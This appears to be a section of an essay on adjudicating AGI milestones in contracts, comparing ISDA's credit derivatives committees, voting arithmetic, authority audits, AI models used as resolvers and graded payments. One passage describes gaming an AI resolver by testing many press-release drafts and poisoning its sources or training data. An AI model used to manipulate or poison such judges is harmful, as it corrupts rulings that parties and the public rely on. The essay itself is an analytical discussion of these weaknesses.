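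The committee needs 80% of the votes to find that a credit event has occurred. If all 11 members vote, nine must agree, so three can block a decision. If they do, the question goes to three independent people, who hear arguments from both sides and make a binding ruling. GlobalCapital's *ISDA overhaul is grounds for dancing in the street* describes a case that was heading to such a ruling because the committee could not reach 80% on whether a government intervention at the Portuguese bank Novo Banco was a credit event.

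The credit derivatives committees rarely deadlock. They dealt with 142 questions in about five years, and parties had used external review only four times in all, according to ISDA's *Function, Governance and Membership of the Credit Derivatives Determinations Committees* (2024), an independent review that the trade body commissioned. The committees answered about 57% of the questions within 30 days. Most people consulted for the review thought the decisions were generally right, although nine of the organisations consulted were committee members.

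The review's greatest concern was conflicts of interest. A bank that has bought protection against a company's default gains if the committee finds that the company has defaulted. The banks usually send lawyers, not traders, but the rules let those lawyers know their bank's overall position and don't stop the traders from lobbying them. A member can't step aside because of a conflict unless the question is about the member itself or an affiliate. Regulators supervise the banks, but the body that administers the committees doesn't check whether members follow the conflict rules, and other traders have no way to find out. One regulator pointed out that the banks involved in manipulating LIBOR, a benchmark interest rate, also had conflict policies.

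A panel judging AI milestones could easily repeat some of the other problems. Some members were reluctant to cast a minority vote because other traders had accused dissenters of voting for their own profit. In May 2023, someone asked whether Credit Suisse had suffered a bankruptcy event and attached more than a thousand pages without identifying the relevant facts. Some members read written arguments that the other side never saw.

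The committee's rules also require members to act in a "commercially reasonable manner" but don't specify how sure they have to be. The reviewers recommended deciding facts on the balance of probabilities, so that a fact is established if it is more likely than not. For cases with too little evidence, they proposed a verdict of "not proven", which would settle the matter unless someone in the market reopened it with new information. This verdict would suit AGI claims, because a panel that rejects a claim for lack of evidence shouldn't have to declare that the system isn't AGI.

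Reform has been slow. In July 2025 the committees gave the power to change their rules to a separate body of 18 firms, which cannot take part in rulings on credit events. O'Malia (2025), in *Strengthening DC Governance*, describes this as a way to separate rule-making from ruling on cases. According to the Credit Derivatives Governance Committee's *GC Meeting February 2026 Minutes* (2026), the change also left the committees unable to adapt their procedures in the middle of a case. The Credit Derivatives Determinations Committees' *Proposed Amendments to the ISDA Credit Derivatives Determinations Committee Rules* (2026), a draft from March, would restore a limited version of that power.

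The same draft calls for the committees to publish fuller reasons for their decisions, but dissenting views would be left out unless the voting members unanimously agreed to include them. A single member could therefore keep a dissent out of the published reasons. The reviewers had wanted the reasons to explain the minority's view too, to show that honest members can disagree. They had also recommended up to three independent members. Market participants broadly supported this in ISDA's (2024) consultation, but the voting members announced for 2026 were still all financial firms.

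### What an AI panel can borrow

An AI panel could copy several features of the ISDA committees. Their members are in place before a dispute starts, a deadlocked question goes to other people, and the people who write the rules don't decide the disputes. The review also recommends a checklist that requires anyone who raises a question to cite the document and page supporting each part of the claim. A developer that claimed to have achieved AGI could cite evidence in the same way for each condition in the definition.

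Both bodies, however, decide the same kind of question repeatedly, which helps keep them honest. The reviewers heard the argument that members vote fairly because a bank that gains from a ruling this year may lose from the same precedent next year. If a panel rules on AGI only once, its members have no later case to worry about, and nobody can judge them by their record.

Practice cases could replace some of that experience. Before signing, the parties could ask the panel to rule on GPT-4, o3 and Astra and explain its reasons. If the rulings surprised them, they could reword the definition or change the members while neither side had much to lose. Capability thresholds are more like credit events in that they come up often, because developers release several models a year. A panel that ruled on whether each new model had reached OpenAI's Critical level would build a set of precedents.

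Evidence is harder to handle, because the Determinations Committees may rely only on information that is public or that they can publish, whereas an AI panel might have to examine an unreleased model. The ISDA reviewers considered a similar problem with private loans. One idea was to let a law firm inspect the documents in confidence, but the market would then depend on one firm's judgement, and the firm couldn't publish its full reasons. An AI panel could reduce this problem by letting experts from both sides see the evidence in confidence, but the public would still have to trust part of the ruling without seeing the evidence for it.

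The committees also start with detailed definitions. The reviewers opposed letting members consider criteria such as the "best interests of the credit derivatives market", because such vague criteria would make rulings unpredictable. An AGI clause that doesn't define "most" or "outperform" gives its panel similar discretion.

### Five judges who are right 70% of the time

Suppose five judges assess a system independently and each has a 70% chance of being right. A majority is right whenever at least three of them are:

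10 × 0.7³ × 0.3² + 5 × 0.7⁴ × 0.3 + 0.7⁵ = 0.837

The panel is right about 84% of the time, more often than any one member. With 11 such judges, the figure is 92%. The French mathematician Condorcet showed in 1785 that if independent judges are each more likely to be right than wrong, their majority becomes almost certain to be right as the group grows. If each is more likely to be wrong, the majority becomes less reliable as the group grows. Five judges who are each right 40% of the time produce a correct majority 32% of the time.

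The drafter can use the same arithmetic to choose a voting rule.

| Votes needed to declare the milestone | Chance of recognising a real one | Chance of declaring a false one |
|---|---|---|
| Two of five | 97% | 47% |
| Three of five | 84% | 16% |
| Four of five | 53% | 3% |

A rule requiring four votes out of five, the same 80% that the Determinations Committees use, might suit a large payment that would be hard to recover. The same rule would be dangerous for triggering a safety duty, because the panel would miss nearly half of the real cases. Requiring only two votes would be better for a safety duty if the safeguards were cheap. Aguilera Briones similarly observes that it is reasonable for a definition meant to trigger early protection to produce false alarms that would be unacceptable in a standard for settling claims.

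These figures assume that the judges make mistakes independently. If all five rely on the same benchmark report, and it is right 70% of the time, the panel is also right 70% of the time. If they rely on it in half of their cases and judge independently in the rest, the panel is right about 77% of the time. Judges who all own shares in the developer may also be biased in the same direction, and adding more shareholders to the panel won't correct this. Rewarding judges for matching the majority, as Polymarket's token system does, also makes their votes less independent.

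Members could stay independent by testing the system separately and writing down a provisional verdict before they meet. They should still discuss the case afterwards, because one may have noticed a cheat that the others missed. Choosing members from different fields also helps, but only if each understands enough to do better than chance.

### When there is no right answer to find

Condorcet's result also assumes that the question has one correct answer. "Did this system finish the task without help?" has one even if the judges disagree, but "Is this system AGI?" may not when the definition is vague. Two judges can agree on every test score and still disagree about AGI because they weight the abilities differently. Without a correct answer, it makes no sense to say that a judge is right 70% of the time.

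Suppose that 60% of qualified experts would call a system AGI and 40% would not, even though they have all seen the same evidence. A panel of five drawn at random from a large pool of these experts, deciding by majority vote, would say "yes" 68% of the time and "no" 32% of the time. The parties could therefore get a different answer just because they drew different people, even if no panel made a mistake.

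A panel in this position has no answer to discover, so it settles the matter by its authority. The Forecasting Research Institute's panel does this fairly openly, since forecasters answering its AGI question predict what most of the panel will conclude. This can be useful. Two companies may mainly need to know who gets paid, and economists benefit from using the same recession dates even if another committee would have chosen a different month. But a panel that has chosen between reasonable meanings of AGI should say so when it explains its ruling, because readers may otherwise take the ruling as new evidence about what the system can do.

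If a ruling rests on authority, people need to know where that authority comes from. Aguilera Briones proposes an audit of who wrote the definition, who gains from the verdict, who certifies that a system meets the definition, who can check or appeal the decision, and who can revise the definition. The audit doesn't produce a score, and the fact that someone gains from the verdict doesn't prove the definition is bad. The first three rows below follow his account, and the fourth applies the same questions to credit defaults.

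| Arrangement | Who writes the terms | Who certifies | What outside check exists | Who revises the terms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's Preparedness Framework | OpenAI | Its leadership, advised by an internal safety group | None; verification is internal | OpenAI, which publishes its reasons |
| Anthropic's safety policy | Anthropic | Anthropic | A stated aim of outside review | Anthropic, with a public record of changes |
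| Microsoft and OpenAI's 2025 terms | The two companies | OpenAI, then an expert panel | The panel, but no public appeal | The two companies |
| Credit defaults | ISDA | The Determinations Committees | Three independent reviewers, after a deadlock | The governance committee, for the procedures |

An interested party wrote the terms in all four cases. The cases differ more in the other columns, so a developer could improve one part of its arrangement without changing the rest. For example, OpenAI could keep its framework and let outsiders certify whether a model is Critical. The people a mistake would harm have no role in any of the first three cases.

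Whoever can revise a milestone's definition can change the result without changing the ruling. Microsoft and OpenAI changed their own terms twice. A country that writes another organisation's benchmark into its law may have no say when that organisation changes the test. Aguilera Briones argues that such a country should be able to challenge the imported standard and refuse a revision, though it doesn't have to write its own. He also wants any change to apply only to later results, so that nobody can move the threshold after seeing a score.

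The audit can't remove conflicts of interest, as the new governance committee that oversees the credit committees shows. Its charter requires members to disclose conflicts and step aside where appropriate, according to the law firm Ashurst. S&P Global was one of its original members, and ISDA (2026) announced in June that ISDA and the governance committee had chosen S&P Global Market Intelligence to run the credit committees' administration. The choice may have been sound, but outsiders would reasonably want to know who voted on it.

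### AI models as resolvers

A contract could also give the decision to an AI model. a16z crypto proposes that the creator of a prediction market fix the model's exact version, instructions and sources in advance and record them on a blockchain, a public ledger that is hard to alter. The model later reads the evidence, and its answer determines who gets paid.

The main attraction of using a model as the judge is predictability. a16z crypto argues that the model doesn't have to be perfect, because traders can adjust their prices for its known weaknesses. Before betting, they could also test it on far more imaginary cases than a human panel would answer. For instance, a trader could give the model Brockman's remarks about Astra and see whether it counted them as an announcement.

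The same openness helps anyone who wants to cheat. A company could try hundreds of versions of a press release on the model and publish the one that produced the ruling it wanted. a16z crypto acknowledges that people might plant false stories in the model's sources or, with much more effort, in its training data, and recommends using several varied sources. It also accepts that models misread articles and invent facts. The proposal gives no measured error rate for such rulings, so it supports running trials but doesn't show that the method works.

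a16z crypto says that a model has no financial stake in the outcome. Its maker may have one, however. If an OpenAI model ruled on whether OpenAI had built AGI, the company would have trained the judge of its own claim. It wouldn't have to cheat for this to matter, since ordinary training on how to discuss AGI or the company's products could tilt the answer. A competitor's model might have the opposite tilt. Anthropic's use of its own models to rate how much of its research Claude leads raises a similar doubt.

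One remedy is to use models from several companies, but they learn from much of the same text and may make the same mistakes, so a vote among five of them could be much less reliable than the 84% calculation suggests. An independent body would also have to keep a working copy of each model, because a company may withdraw an old version before the contract ends. A model chosen in 2026 might have to judge a far more capable system in 2032. It could probably still check whether a named laboratory had published a certain score, but it would be poorly suited to examining the system itself.

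### Several criteria, graded payments and fixed dates

Some contracts can reduce the need for a judge by requiring a system to meet a set number of criteria, as Marcus and Brundage did with eight tasks out of ten. Suppose a contract uses five independent tests, and a system that has reached the milestone has an 80% chance of passing each one, while a system that hasn't has a 10% chance. If the contract requires at least three passes, the first system will qualify 94% of the time and the second less than 1% of the time. With a single test, those figures would be 80% and 10%.

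The benefit of using several tests, like that of using several human judges, depends on their errors being independent. A developer that trains on similar questions for all five tests could raise every score at once. Counting passes, like taking a plain average of scores, can also hide a serious gap, such as a lack of long-term memory. A drafter can address this by making one or two criteria compulsory and letting the others count towards the total.

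Graded payments make any single cut-off less important. Suppose a developer earns $100 million if its system scores at least 90% on a benchmark. A dispute over whether it scored 89% or 91% is then worth $100 million. If the contract instead pays $2 million for every percentage point above 50, the same dispute is worth $4 million. Both sides have less reason to fight, and the developer has less reason to manipulate a borderline result.

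Graded payment is less useful when measurements differ widely. Under the same terms, the payment would be $25.4 million for Astra's 62.7% on ARC-AGI-3 and $99.8 million for its 99.9%, so the companies would still have to agree on a harness. A contract could also grade the panel's decision, paying 60% of the sum if three of five members say "yes", so that one doubtful vote would change the payment by a fifth of the sum instead of all of it. Grading suits payments better than duties that can't be divided, such as whether to release a model.

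A fixed date needs no panel, which helps explain why Microsoft and OpenAI ended up with a date. A contract can also use a date as a backstop to a panel. Suppose one company pays another $1 billion a year until a panel finds AGI or until the end of 2030, whichever comes first. A dispute that starts in January 2028 is worth at most $3 billion, and one that starts in January 2030 at most $1 billion. The companies can therefore tolerate a vaguer definition as the date approaches. Dates work poorly as safety triggers, because a law that required safeguards from 2030 would do nothing about a dangerous model released in 2028.
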